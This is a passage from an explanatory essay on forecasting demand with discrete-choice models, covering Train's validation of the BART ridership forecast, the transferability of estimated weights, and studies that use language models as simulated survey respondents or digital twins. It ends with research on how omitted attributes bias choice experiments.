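The Bay Area Rapid Transit system, or BART, is an electric railway that opened around San Francisco in the early 1970s. Commuters there had cars and buses but nothing quite like it. McFadden (2002) writes in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that the official 1973 forecast had BART carrying about 15% of all work trips. The forecast was loosely based on a gravity model, which assumes that travel between two zones of a region rises with the number of people or jobs in them and falls with the travel time. McFadden says it also contained "a dollop of BART boosterism".

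McFadden's team modelled individual commuters instead. One of its members, Kenneth Train, published a model and a test of it: Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, fitted a logit model to 771 workers as they travelled in 1972, before BART was available. Of these, 429 drove alone, 178 shared a car, 134 walked to a bus and 30 drove to one. The model included the time and cost of each option, along with facts about the household such as its income and number of cars. These were the main weights:

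| One extra minute of | Change in utility | Value, as a share of after-tax pay |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | −0.0689 | 243% |
| Riding in a car | −0.0644 | 227% |
| Waiting for a transfer | −0.0538 | 190% |
| Time between buses at the first stop | −0.0318 | 112% |
| Riding on a bus | −0.0259 | 91% |

The last column is each weight divided by 0.0284, the utility lost by spending one minute's pay. Surprisingly, commuters disliked a minute in a car more than a minute on a bus. Train attributes this to the strain of driving in rush-hour traffic, and points out that much of what people dislike about public transport, such as discomfort and the risk of crime, hardly grows with the length of the ride. The alternative-specific constants therefore captured those dislikes, along with everything else unmeasured.

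To predict the use of BART, Train added three options to each commuter's list: walking, taking a bus or driving to the station. He could calculate the times and costs of each. The constants were harder to set because nobody in the 1972 sample had taken BART. Train gave BART on foot and BART by bus the constant for walking to a bus, which was zero by convention. He gave BART by car the constant for driving to a bus, −5.49, and that option's weights for the number of drivers and cars in the household.

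Consider an invented commuter who earns ten cents a minute and could walk to either a bus or BART. Over the round trip, BART saves 40 minutes on board, needs 10 more minutes of walking and costs 60 cents more. The waiting is the same. The difference in utility in BART's favour is

40 × 0.0259 − 10 × 0.0689 − 6 × 0.0284 = 0.18

where the 6 is 60 cents expressed as minutes of pay. The exponential of 0.18 is 1.2, so the model makes this commuter 1.2 times as likely to walk to BART as to walk to the bus. Every number in that sum comes from measured attributes. The calculation is right only if BART and the bus are equally attractive in all other respects, which is the assumption that the borrowed constant contains.

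Train mentions that he could instead have treated all three BART options like walking to a bus. For a household with two drivers and two cars, the borrowed terms for BART by car add up to −5.49 + 2 × 0.990 + 2.33 = −1.18. Under the other assumption they would be zero, and the odds of this household's commuter driving to BART would be about 3.3 times as high. The 1972 data could not show which assumption was better.

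### What the commuters did

Train compared the model's predictions with what a sample of workers did in 1975. The predictions used these workers' circumstances and estimates of the travel times they faced, so the test didn't also depend on guessing in 1972 how the region would change.

| Way of getting to work | Predicted (%) | Observed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.19 | 59.53 |
| Sharing a car | 20.95 | 21.57 |
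| Bus, reached on foot | 11.37 | 10.71 |
| Bus, reached by car | 2.20 | 1.42 |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.53 | 0.63 |
| BART, reached by bus | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| BART, reached by car | 3.94 | 5.20 |
| All BART | 12.29 | 6.77 |

The model predicted nearly twice the actual use of BART. The whole excess came from its prediction for people walking to the station, which was 6.9 percentage points too high, while its predictions for the other two ways of reaching BART were too low. Four people in the sample, or 0.63%, walked to BART, which implies that the sample had about 635 people and that the model predicted about 48 of them would walk.

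An error in one row can matter more than the total suggests. The model implied that 61% of BART's commuters would arrive on foot and 32% by car, but in the sample 9% arrived on foot and 77% by car. A planner who relied on the model would have built far too few parking spaces, even after scaling the total down to the actual number of passengers.

The size of the error gives a rough measure of the missing remainder. If all commuters had been alike, lowering the share from 7.53% to 0.63% would have required a constant of about −2.55 instead of the zero borrowed from the bus. By the model's weights, that is equivalent to 37 extra minutes of walking per round trip. Because commuters differed, the correction required in a logit model is even larger.

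### Two ways for a new option to differ

In a model like Train's, a weight is generic if it applies to every option that has the attribute. For example, the weight on walking applies to all the ways of using public transport. Train uses the term *non-genericity* for two ways in which BART might not fit. BART could have important attributes that no earlier mode had, such as the look of its stations or the neighbourhoods around them, which would make u large in the formula for g. Or it could share an attribute with buses that people value differently on BART, which would make b wrong.

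Train had specific reasons to suspect that the weights were wrong for BART. Its trains were more comfortable than buses, so a minute on board might bother people less. Passengers generally waited indoors, so waiting might bother them less too, both at the first station and at transfers. Car parks surrounded many stations, which could make walking there more unpleasant than walking along a pavement to a bus stop. Train fitted new models to the 1975 sample with separate weights for BART and found no statistically significant difference for any of these four attributes.

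That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because only about 43 people in the 1975 sample used BART, and four of them walked to the station. With so few people, a fairly large difference in how they value the walk could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

Train looked for attributes that only BART had by refitting the original model to the 1975 sample and giving BART reached on foot its own constant. If BART and the bus had been equally attractive apart from the measured attributes, this constant would have been close to zero, the bus's constant. It was significantly lower, and Train concluded that BART reached on foot had unmeasured attributes that put people off, which helped to explain why the forecast was too high.

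A constant can't show which attributes these were. McFadden later explained that the team had overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport, which is closer to a wrong weight than to a new attribute. The two accounts may be compatible. BART has fewer stations than a bus network has stops, so the walks were probably longer. If the twentieth minute of a walk is worse than the fifth, a straight line fitted to walks to bus stops will make long walks look too attractive. A model refitted with the same straight line could then put the shortfall into the constant for reaching BART on foot, where it would look like a new attribute. Extending a line beyond the measured range carried the same risk with the 32 GB ebook reader.

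Train also considered whether the error arose because logit models can exaggerate demand when a new option resembles an existing one. The original model overpredicted total public transport use by 37%. Two models that grouped bus and BART together still overpredicted it by 35% and 22%, so similarity between the options explained at most part of the error.

### When the description is wrong

Even correct weights give a wrong answer if the amounts they multiply are wrong. The walking times Train used came from computer simulations of the transit network. For 1972, researchers had updated a simulation of the 1965 network. For 1975, they took a simulation of the network that planners expected by 1980 and removed the bus lines that didn't exist yet, but left the walking times unchanged, even though people on average have further to walk when there are fewer bus lines.

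The average walk to a bus in the 1972 data was 1.78 times as long as in the 1975 data, although the bus system had changed little. If someone's true round-trip walk was 17.8 minutes and the data recorded 10, the model would make the odds of taking the bus about 1.7 times too high. This fits the model's errors, since it predicted too many bus passengers and too few people driving alone. The walking times to BART were more reliable, because planners knew fairly well where the stations would be. Train called these conclusions tentative and planned to repeat the tests with travel times calculated by hand.

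The phone maker could make the same kind of mistake with the casing. If the supplier that gave it the 100-gram figure counts waste differently from whoever produced the 200-gram figure for repairability, the prediction will be wrong no matter how well the survey measured people's dislike of waste.

### Where the famous 6.3% comes from

McFadden's account of the forecast is much more flattering than Train's. He reports that the team predicted BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, and that it carried 6.2% in 1975. Econlib, an online economics reference, also compares McFadden's 6.3% with the official forecast of 15%. But McFadden concedes that the team was "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated both walking to public transport and bus use once BART was running.

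Train's paper contains a calculation that produces the same figures. Train had found that BART on foot was the main problem, so he checked how well the model predicted everything else. He dropped the four people who had walked to BART and removed that option from everyone else's list. In a logit model, this leaves the ratios between the other options unchanged, so their shares rise to make up the removed share. The predicted share for BART by car rises to 5.29%, against 5.23% observed, and the share for BART by bus rises to 1.05%, against 0.95%. The two shares total 6.34% predicted and 6.18% observed.

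The Nobel lecture shows that this is the famous result. Its table gives predicted shares of 55.8% for driving alone, 22.9% for sharing a car, 14.9% for the bus and 6.3% for BART. Train's predicted and observed shares without BART on foot all match the lecture's to one decimal place. The table also covers 631 people, which is Train's sample of 635 minus the four who walked to BART. The lecture presents the table as a test of the model's predictions for BART and doesn't mention leaving anyone out.

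The 6.3% is the model's prediction for BART after Train removed the option that the model predicted least accurately. The same model predicted 12.3% for BART as a whole. If the official forecast of 15% refers to comparable commuters, the 12.3% was closer to that forecast than to the 6.8% who actually used BART.

Train's step was a sensible way to find out where the model failed, but using it in a forecast would have required knowing in 1972 that the borrowed constant would work for people in cars but not for people on foot. The lecture gives the adjusted figure a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so any result from about 1% to 11% would have been consistent with the model, and McFadden acknowledges that the team was lucky to come so close.

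The lecture's table also contains better evidence for the method, because it totals the predicted probabilities separately for the people who made each choice. The 39 people who took BART had an average predicted probability of doing so of 29%, compared with 4% for those who drove alone and about 6% for those who shared a car or took a bus. Leaving aside BART reached on foot, the model was quite good at identifying who would use a railway that nobody in its original data had taken.

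It did this without any information about individual tastes, since the weights were the same for everyone. The differences came from people's circumstances, such as their travel times, their pay and how many cars they had. A phone maker has less variation in circumstances to use, because all its customers can buy the same phones at the same prices. Differences in how they would value a recycled casing therefore have to come from differences in the b's and in u.

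### Weights for one person, in another place and time

Small and Winston describe a study by Brownstone and Train in which the b's varied widely. Participants chose among hypothetical cars that ran on petrol, natural gas, methanol or electricity. The weight on luggage space averaged 1.70, with a standard deviation of 5.99 across people. An average person would have given up 30% of a typical car's luggage space for 100 miles of extra range, but someone whose weight on luggage space was one standard deviation higher would have given up less than 7%. The analyst therefore needs each buyer's own weights, for example from a hierarchical model, because average weights would miss most of the variation.

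Weights can also differ between groups of people and change over time. Talvitie and Kirshner (1978), in *Specification, Transferability and the Effect of Data Outliers*, compared travel models for Washington, Minneapolis–St Paul and the San Francisco area before and after BART. They concluded that the coefficients didn't appear to carry over within a region, between regions or over time, though they called the evidence occasionally contradictory. A statistically detectable change doesn't necessarily ruin a forecast, but it makes the b's more uncertain than the original survey's margins of error indicate.

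The estimated value of travel time also depends on the choice of model. Small and Winston print another logit model of Bay Area commuters before BART, with fewer variables and a single weight for time in any vehicle. Its estimate for that time is 49% of the wage, whereas Train's model gives 91% for buses and 227% for cars. Train reports that forcing cars and public transport to share one weight lowers the estimated value of time, and that the data reject the restriction. An analyst applying an existing value of travel time to a new railway could therefore start from very different numbers for much the same commuters.

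### Signs that the remainder is large

Nobody can estimate u before people have faced the new attribute, but the same kind of remainder can be estimated for existing options. In the simpler model that Small and Winston print, these remainders appear as constants of −0.89 for driving alone, −1.78 for driving to a bus and −2.15 for sharing a car, all relative to walking to a bus. At that model's weight on time in a vehicle, sharing a car has a disadvantage, beyond its time and cost, equal to 107 minutes of travel. Small and Winston suggest that the nuisance of arranging the ride explains it. Measured attributes will probably leave a lot unexplained about a new option too, since they leave this much unexplained about options that people have used for years.

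The spread of these constants gives a crude margin of error. With walking to a bus counted as zero, the four constants have a standard deviation of about 0.96. If a forecaster's guess for a new mode's constant is off by that much, the predicted odds of choosing that mode will be too high or too low by a factor of 2.6. Four constants are a small sample, but a factor of 2.6 is more realistic than the factor of 1 implied by assuming no remainder. A phone maker could do the same with the constants for different brands, or with any attribute whose measured value it can compare with the value predicted from the attribute's benefits. A stricter check is to hide the measured value and predict it as if the attribute were new.

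Another sign is a prediction that changes a lot when the analyst borrows from a different option. For the household with two drivers and two cars, the predicted odds of driving to BART differed by a factor of 3.3 between two assumptions that Train thought worth considering. Similar answers would have been mildly reassuring, though both could still have been wrong in the same direction.

It also helps to list everything people will notice about the new attribute and cross off whatever the measured benefits cover. Comfortable trains, indoor waiting and stations surrounded by car parks were all predictable before BART opened, but the model included none of them. The list is a more reliable guide to whether the remainder is large than to whether it is positive or negative. Two of those three differences favour BART over the bus, yet the remainder for people on foot was strongly negative. For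 the recycled casing, avoided waste is crossed off and is worth $5 to the buyer in the example. Looks, texture and doubts about strength remain, and could easily raise or lower the value by more than $5. For the phone that reads blood sugar, nothing would be crossed off, so the whole value would be remainder.

In his lecture, McFadden calls the team's way of assigning a constant to BART far inferior to later market research methods, and the 2002 article recommends asking people what they would do in well-designed hypothetical choices. Brownstone and Train's survey of cars did this for fuels not yet on sale. It recorded much of what a buyer might care about for every car, including price, range, size, luggage space and other aspects of performance. Their model still included separate terms for liking or disliking each of the three unconventional fuels, and they could estimate these terms only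 because the survey had offered people cars that used those fuels.

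## Predicting a value from a description with a language model

The list of benefits for the recycled casing left out its looks, its texture and buyers' doubts about its strength. Large language models learn from product reviews and forums, where people have written a great deal about such things. An analyst can describe the casing to a model, have the model choose between phones as a customer would, and estimate a part-worth from the choices.

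### Surveying a model

In *Using LLMs for Market Research*, Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025) tested this procedure against surveys of people. They told the model that it was a customer, selected at random while shopping for a laptop, who always had the option not to buy. In each question, they described two laptops by brand, price, memory, storage and screen size, and asked which one, if either, the customer bought. The model replied in a sentence, and a program recorded the choice.

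The analyst sends every question many times, with the language model's randomness set high enough for the answers to vary. Respondent fatigue isn't a limit, so the survey can include every possible pair of products. The laptop attributes combine into 108 laptops, which form 5,778 pairs, so asking about each pair 50 times gives 288,900 answers. The analyst then fits a logit model to the answers and calculates willingness to pay, as in a human survey. To value a recycled casing, the analyst would add a line about the casing to each phone's description.

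Small changes to the questions can greatly change a model's valuations. Brand and colleagues randomised the order of the options because the GPT models they used tended to pick whichever came first. In an early test with toothpaste, a model's choices implied that fluoride was worth $3.40, close to the $3.27 that other researchers had measured in people. When Brand and colleagues instead asked the model directly how much more it would pay for fluoride, the median answer was $1.00. With a later model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate was $4.42 in the early test but $8.20 in a larger survey that also varied the flavour. People who took the larger survey valued fluoride at $2.60.

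A language model links repairability to the casing through associations it learned from text, whereas a hierarchical model uses a covariance estimated from people who answered about both. If people who praise repairable phones also tend to write warmly about recycled materials, the language model can reproduce that pattern without anyone listing the benefits the two have in common. However, nobody can look up the strength of the association or its margin of error. The text is also a poor sample of buyers, since few people review phones they decided not to buy.

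Asking a language model more often gives a more precise measure of its own choices, but doesn't correct them where they differ from people's. In one survey, about 3.5 million answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo implied a value of $1,074 for a projector built into a laptop, and a random 1% of those answers implied $1,075. People valued the projector at roughly $320, less than a third as much.

### Three features held back from tuning

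An analyst who has earlier surveys of people can *fine-tune* the model on them, which means training it further on examples of the desired behaviour. Brand and colleagues turned each human answer into an example containing the question in its usual form and the person's choice. A survey of 300 people who each make 12 choices yields 3,600 examples.

Brand and colleagues ran five such surveys in the United States in April 2024, each with about 300 people. In one, the toothpastes came in mint, cinnamon and strawberry. In another, with different people, they also came in cucumber and pancake. Two laptop surveys differed in the same way, with the projector only in the second. The researchers tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the first survey of each pair and then gave it the questions from the second, so the tuning data contained nothing about cucumber, pancake or the projector.

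| Feature held back | People | Untuned model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cucumber flavour | Negative | Positive | Negative, within 30% of people's value |
| Pancake flavour | About −$7.00 | Positive | −$2.40 |
| Built-in projector | About $320 | $1,074 | Close to people's value |

(The $320 is an average of the separate estimates for men and women, $288 and $351.)

The untuned model seems to have favoured novelty for its own sake. The instructions mentioned that some toothpastes had new flavours, and the model sometimes rejected both products on offer in favour of trying one of those. People who read nearly the same sentence mostly wanted mint.

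The tuned model correctly predicted that people would put a negative value on the pancake flavour, but its estimate was only about a third of the actual size. The toothpastes cost between $0.99 and $2.99, so no realistic discount would make up for the flavour by either figure. A manufacturer using the tuned model would therefore have made the right decision about whether to launch it, but might have made the wrong one using the untuned model.

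Three features is a very small sample, and two of them are flavours of the same product. The untuned model also overvalued all three, so any tuning that lowered its valuations of new features would have improved all three estimates, even if the model learned nothing specific about pancakes or projectors. Testing a feature that the untuned model *undervalued* would have been more informative.

The projector result was also fragile. Brand and colleagues repeated the tuning with each person's income and gender added to the instructions, then asked the model about customers of different incomes, genders and political parties. The projector's estimated value was between $169 and $196 for all eight groups, a little over half of what people would pay.

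All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o, a newer model than GPT-3.5 Turbo, valued the projector at $333 without any tuning, so better models may need less human survey data. But that is only one feature, and other models' valuations of ordinary laptops varied widely at the time. Two versions of Claude valued the MacBook brand far more than people did, while the smallest Llama model undervalued most attributes.

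No one seems to have published a repeat of the held-back test with models from 2026. The closest recent work, *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026), reran six published conjoint studies on political topics such as immigration and housing, using simulated respondents. Each was given the demographics of a real participant and the same choices to make. The simulations sometimes correctly predicted whether an attribute made an option more or less popular, but they did poorly on the size of the effect, differences between groups and individual choices. The results also varied from model to model.

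Hung and colleagues chose affordable models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so their results may understate what the best current models can do. But the models' training data may have included descriptions of these well-known studies, which should have made the task easier than it would be for a new attribute.

### Other products and other people

Brand and colleagues also took the model they had tuned on laptops and tested it on a survey about tablets. The attributes were the same, but the levels were mostly lower. The tablets had 4 or 8 GB of memory and cost $450 to $650, whereas the laptops had 8 to 32 GB and cost $1,000 to $1,400. Tuning moved the estimates for brand, storage and memory further from people's values. It brought the estimate for screen size closer but gave it the wrong sign, so a tablet maker would have concluded that buyers wanted smaller screens.

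Tuning also failed to teach the model how groups of people differ. Before tuning, it exaggerated some differences. People earning under $50,000 would pay $17.80 for an extra gigabyte of laptop memory, and people earning over $150,000 would pay $19.40, but the untuned model's figures were −$4.40 and $99.60. When the instructions described a customer with the lower income, the model declined to buy 95% of the time, while people declined 49% of the time.

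After tuning, the differences nearly disappeared. The table shows what men and women would pay for a MacBook instead of a Microsoft Surface, and for the projector.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| MacBook: people in the survey used for tuning | −$47 | $165 |
| MacBook: people in the test survey | −$50 | $249 |
| MacBook: untuned model | −$74 | −$73 |
| MacBook: tuned model | $45 | $57 |
| Projector: people in the test survey | $288 | $351 |
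| Projector: untuned model | $756 | $977 |
| Projector: tuned model | $176 | $171 |

In the top row, the tuning data contained a gap of more than $200 between men and women, but the tuned model reproduced a gap of only $12, even though every example stated the customer's gender. The gap in the data is easy to detect with an ordinary logit model fitted separately to men and women, which is how Brand and colleagues measured it. They suggest that a company interested in particular groups may have to tune a separate model for each.

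*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) found a similar pattern on a larger scale. It tuned models on many experiments and tested them on 40 studies left out of the tuning. Tuning brought the overall spread of the models' answers much closer to that of human answers, but it didn't necessarily make the models better at predicting single responses. That may be enough for a phone maker setting one price for everybody, but a shopping assistant acting for one person needs to predict that person's responses.

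### Correcting the model with human answers

A model's ratings can be right on average and still give the wrong estimate of an attribute's effect. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) shows this with a calculation about political affiliation, and the same calculation applies to phone casings. Suppose a model that rates phones out of ten rates those with recycled casings half a point higher than people do and those with ordinary casings half a point lower. If half the phones are of each type, the errors average zero. But the estimated effect of a recycled casing is the difference between the two groups' average ratings, so it is a full point too high.

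Errors of this sort don't shrink as the model gives more answers. *Large Language Models for Market Research* (Wang, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) combined 50 human choices between COVID-19 vaccines with growing numbers of choices by language models. The estimated part-worths didn't get closer to the true ones, and with most models they got worse.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to put some of the same questions to both people and the model. From these questions, the analyst learns how likely a person is to choose each option, given the attributes and the model's choice. The analyst then applies that relationship to a much larger set of questions that only the model has answered, and fits the logit model to the predicted human choices. In the vaccine study, this reduced the amount of human data needed for a given accuracy by 25% to 80%. (The journal version of *Large Language Models for Market Research*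 acknowledges funding from OpenAI, whose models did best in the study.)

The method also works at a much larger scale. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used more than four million observations from a survey about delivery options. Correcting the language model's choices using 10% of the human data gave more accurate part-worth estimates than that 10% alone. Using the model's choices without correction made the estimates slightly less accurate.

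Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research*, developed the idea further. Their method treats whatever the model produces, including its written reasoning, as a clue to what a person would choose. It then replaces the answer to each question with

adjusted answer = g + (w / e) × (y − g)

Here g is the human answer predicted from the attributes and the model's output, and y is the person's real answer, if there is one. The variable w is 1 if a person answered the question and 0 if nobody did, and e is the probability that a person answered.

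Suppose there are 1,000 questions about phones and people answer a random 100 of them, so e is 0.1. The language model predicts that 60% of people will choose the first phone, both overall and in those 100 questions, but only 45% do. Each human answer corrects the prediction for its question, and dividing by 0.1 multiplies the correction by ten, so that it also covers the nine in ten questions that nobody answered. The adjusted answers average 45%. In large samples, if the questions people answer are chosen at random, the method is at least as precise as using the human answers alone, however bad the language model is.

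Lu and colleagues tested it on the same vaccine survey, in which people chose between vaccines with 11 attributes. GPT-4o correctly predicted only 54% of people's choices, hardly better than a coin toss. The errors below are averages over the 11 part-worths.

| Data used | Average error |
|---|---|
| 50 human choices | 32.0% |
| 50 human choices pooled with 1,000 by GPT-4o | 48.5% |
| 50 human choices, with 1,000 by GPT-4o as clues | 16.5% |
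| 200 human choices | 19.0% |

Just ten people can supply fifty choices, so the saving in human data is impressive. It is less clear how much of it comes from GPT-4o's knowledge of people. GPT-4o was given only the vaccine attributes, which the analyst already had, so Lu and colleagues attribute the gain to better use of those attributes rather than to new information. The error also stayed at about 16% when they increased the number of human choices to 200. Perhaps the prediction step alone, which they had set up to avoid extreme estimates, produced much of the gain.

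The formula cannot be used for a recycled casing if no one has answered a question comparing it with an ordinary one. For those questions, w and e are both zero, so w / e is undefined. Lu and colleagues therefore require e to be above zero for every type of question. The vaccine survey met this requirement because the small human sample covered all 11 attributes. With these methods, a small survey about the casing can replace a large one, but some people still have to take it.

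It is risky to correct a model's estimate for a new attribute using its errors on attributes that people have already judged. In Brand and colleagues' results with the untuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model's estimates were about three times people's value for fluoride, 64% to 90% of people's value for laptop storage and memory, and negative for larger laptop screens, which people liked. No single adjustment would fix all of these errors, and the model's answers don't show which adjustment a recycled casing would need. Fine-tuning is a more flexible way to make the correction, but it also relies on errors on old attributes resembling those on new ones.

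### Digital twins

The methods so far in this section aim to predict averages. A *digital twin* is a language model given one person's past answers, posts or records and asked to answer new questions as that person would. If it worked well, it could predict how that person would value an attribute they were never asked about, without a reference group.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test, in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built digital twins of people who had answered more than 500 questions about their personality, finances, thinking and background, including 40 about whether they would buy a product at a given price. The same people then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from luxury goods to privacy, and the researchers compared each person's answers with their twin's.

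| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. This measure makes the twins look good, because even random answers score 0.629. Twins given 500 of a person's answers scored higher on it than twins given 14 demographic facts, but the difference could easily be chance.

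The correlation is more relevant here, because it measures whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers. Personal data improved the correlation only slightly. By the formula used for the casing, a correlation of 0.2 reduces the uncertainty about one person's answer by about 2%. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's, and were too stereotyped and too rational.

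An earlier project with twins based on two-hour interviews reported a much higher correlation. Peng and colleagues explain that it compared answers across questions for each person, instead of across people for each question. A twin that gave the population's average answer to every question could therefore do well on the earlier measure without showing anything about how people differ.

Twins can also get average purchase rates wrong. In Lu and colleagues' study of prices, twins built from the same dataset bought products 30% of the time, whereas the real people bought them 44% of the time. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), which uses the same purchase questions, concludes that covering more of a person's life is not enough to make a twin faithful. Its method is meant to identify which past answers should influence which predictions.

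Collecting data specially for twins may be unnecessary. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) built them from an existing German household survey and reached roughly the accuracy of twins based on interviews conducted for that purpose. But the survey had no questions about brands or product choices like those in consumer research, so the result may not carry over to phones.

Posts and reviews could in principle supply information that a survey of product choices lacks. For example, some diabetics mention their condition online, which would help the maker of the phone that reads blood sugar. In *Your Reviews Replicate You*, Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026) used GPT-5.1 to build twins of 200 people active in a Reddit forum about computer monitors. They collected up to 1,000 of each user's posts and comments from across Reddit to find clues about jobs and habits as well as monitors.

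Xuan and colleagues tested the twins on 163 posts in which a user compared two levels of an attribute, such as two types of screen panel, and stated a preference. They gave each twin only what its user had written before that post. They report that the twins predicted 87.73% of these preferences correctly, but also that 149 predictions were correct, which would be 91.4%, so one of the figures must be wrong.

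Both figures are well above the 50% expected from guessing, but guessing is a weak comparison. If most forum users prefer the same type of panel, a model with no information about the individual would beat 50% too. Some users had probably stated the same preference in earlier posts, in which case the twin only had to retrieve it.

Xuan and colleagues then had the twins choose between monitors that differed in five attributes, and estimated part-worths from the 3,200 choices. The monitors had no prices, so the results can't be converted into willingness to pay. Xuan and colleagues also acknowledge that they never asked the real users to make the same choices.

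## Checking what people assumed when the attribute was missing

When a phone survey leaves out durability, buyers still think about it. Someone who sees one phone at $600 and another at $400 may assume the more expensive one will last longer, and choose partly for that reason. Most of the methods so far don't account for this, because they treat each part-worth measured in a survey as the value of the displayed attribute alone.

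Buyers who aren't told how durable the phones are might also ignore durability, assume that every phone is about as durable as their own, or mark phones down because they dislike buying without knowing. If the survey leaves durability out of every description, each of these reactions changes all the phones' utilities by the same amount. The change cancels out when people choose between phones, so it only affects how often they pick "neither". Guesses about durability based on the attributes shown don't cancel out, because they differ from phone to phone.

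*Modeling the Effects of Including/Excluding Attributes in Choice Experiments* (Islam, Louviere and Burke, 2007) describes earlier experiments that found several of these reactions. In some, people gave a missing attribute a below-neutral score, and in others they used their beliefs about price and quality to fill in whichever was missing. But those experiments usually left out information for only one or a few options, so people knew that something was missing. People may not notice that an attribute is missing when a survey never mentions it.

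### How a guess gets into a coefficient

Let p be a phone's price in dollars, d its durability and w the value of one unit of durability. Leaving out everything else, a buyer's utility is

V = −0.02p + wd

The buyer can't see d, so they guess it from the price: d = c + kp. Then

V = −0.02p + w(c + kp) = wc + (−0.02 + wk)p

The term wc is the same for every phone and cancels. What the survey measures as the price coefficient is the part in brackets. The same holds for any attribute:

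measured coefficient = true coefficient + value of what people infer from one more unit of the attribute

If people assume that each extra $100 in price comes with added durability worth 0.3, then wk is 0.003 per dollar and the estimated price coefficient is −0.017 instead of the true −0.02. Collecting more answers makes the estimate more precise but doesn't move it closer to −0.02.

Willingness to pay is the part-worth divided by this coefficient, so every estimate is about 18% too high. The hierarchical model predicted a part-worth of 0.98 for one buyer for the recycled casing. That used to convert to $49 and now converts to $58, although the buyer's taste for recycled casings hasn't changed.

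Adding a separate prediction for durability causes another error. Suppose a new phone costs $100 more than the old one, and the analyst has correctly predicted that its extra durability is worth 0.5. The true difference in utility is −2.0 + 0.5 = −1.5, but the survey's price coefficient gives −1.7 + 0.5 = −1.2. That coefficient already includes 0.3 for the more expensive phone's durability, so the analyst has counted 0.3 of the 0.5 twice. The predicted odds of choosing the new phone over the old one are 1.35 times the true odds.

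If shops don't state durability either, and buyers there make the same guess, −0.017 will predict their choices better than −0.02. It becomes a problem when buyers learn how durable the phones are, or when the analyst adds durability as a separate term.

The casing can cause the same problem if the survey doesn't mention it. Suppose buyers think a repairable phone is 30 percentage points more likely than a sealed one to have a recycled casing, and a recycled casing is worth 0.2 to them. A measured part-worth of 0.5 for repairability then includes 0.06 for the casing they assume, leaving 0.44 for repairability itself. Adding 0.2 for a real recycled casing gives 0.70 for a phone with both features, but the correct figure is 0.64.

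### Pizza and juice

Islam and colleagues tested what happens when a survey leaves attributes out. Their surveys were about delivered pizzas and packaged juices, and always showed the brand and price, plus the type of fruit for juice. Each product had seven other attributes, such as delivery time for pizza or the percentage of real juice, and 32 versions of the survey that differed in which of these they showed. For each version, 18 students from marketing classes looked at 32 pizzas or juices one at a time and said whether they would buy each one.

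Leaving out an attribute never changed the purchase rate by more than 3.4 percentage points. The largest change was for delivery time. Students said they would buy 58.7% of pizzas when it was missing and 55.3% when it was shown. But a purchase rate depends on consistency as well as liking. Someone who mildly likes a pizza will say yes more often if they choose more consistently, without liking it any more. Islam and colleagues therefore fitted a model in which the scale, which reflects how consistently people choose, could change when an attribute was missing.

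For pizza, students chose more consistently when any of the seven attributes was missing. The estimates imply that the model's scale, which is larger when choices are more consistent, rose by between 10% (when free delivery was missing) and 31% (when the type of crust was missing). Once the model allowed for these changes in scale, leaving out an attribute had no significant effect on average utility. A model that didn't allow for them suggested that pizzas became more attractive when the crust was missing and less attractive when salad was missing.

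For juice, consistency clearly improved for four of the seven attributes, and leaving out those four also changed average utility. Juices seemed more attractive without information about pack size, added sugar or packaging, and less attractive without the percentage of real juice.

The estimates can be used to calculate roughly what percentage of real juice students assumed when it was missing. The percentage's contribution to utility was −0.34 at 40%, 0.35 at 70%, and −0.10 when the figure was missing. On a straight line between the first two, −0.10 corresponds to about 51%. Islam and colleagues suggest that students may have assumed a low percentage because many juices on the market have one, but 51% is only slightly below the survey's average level of 55%. For pizza, the same calculation gives an assumed delivery time of 27 minutes, against a survey average of 25. Students who weren't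 shown these attributes couldn't have copied the survey's levels, so they may have been thinking of typical products, if they thought about the attributes at all.

This model can't show whether the price coefficient absorbed the value of a missing attribute, because apart from scale it gives price the same effect in every version. In an earlier conference paper with the same design, *To Include or Exclude Attributes in Choice Experiments*, Louviere and Islam fitted a separate model to each of the 64 versions. Willingness to pay, which isn't affected by differences in scale, still varied widely with the attributes shown. For pizza, the estimates for crust and delivery time were especially sensitive, while for juice, most of the differences depended on whether the survey gave the percentage of real juice.

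This is what the bias formula would lead us to expect, but it isn't proof. Each version had only 576 answers from 18 people, and a price coefficient that is near zero by chance can produce an extreme willingness to pay even if nobody guessed at the missing attributes. Louviere and Islam also report that choices were least noisy when the survey showed every attribute, the opposite of the 2007 result. They don't print that analysis, whereas the 2007 paper gives an estimate for each attribute, so its result deserves more weight.

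Leaving out attributes that a person cares little about seems to do less harm. In *Impact of unimportant attributes in stated choice surveys* (Hess, 2014), 916 rail travellers made eight choices between journeys that differed in fare, travel time, seat reservation, wifi and ticket flexibility. They then said which of the last three they had ignored, and made six more choices without those attributes. Their valuations of the remaining attributes did not change systematically. The attributes they reported ignoring had still counted a little. For example, people who said they had ignored wifi would pay about £1.00 for it, compared with £5.02 for everyone else.

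The travellers had already seen all five attributes, which may have made them less likely to guess in the second round. Hess also cautions that people may infer the levels of missing attributes that do matter to them. Those are the attributes an analyst most needs to predict.

### Modelling the guess

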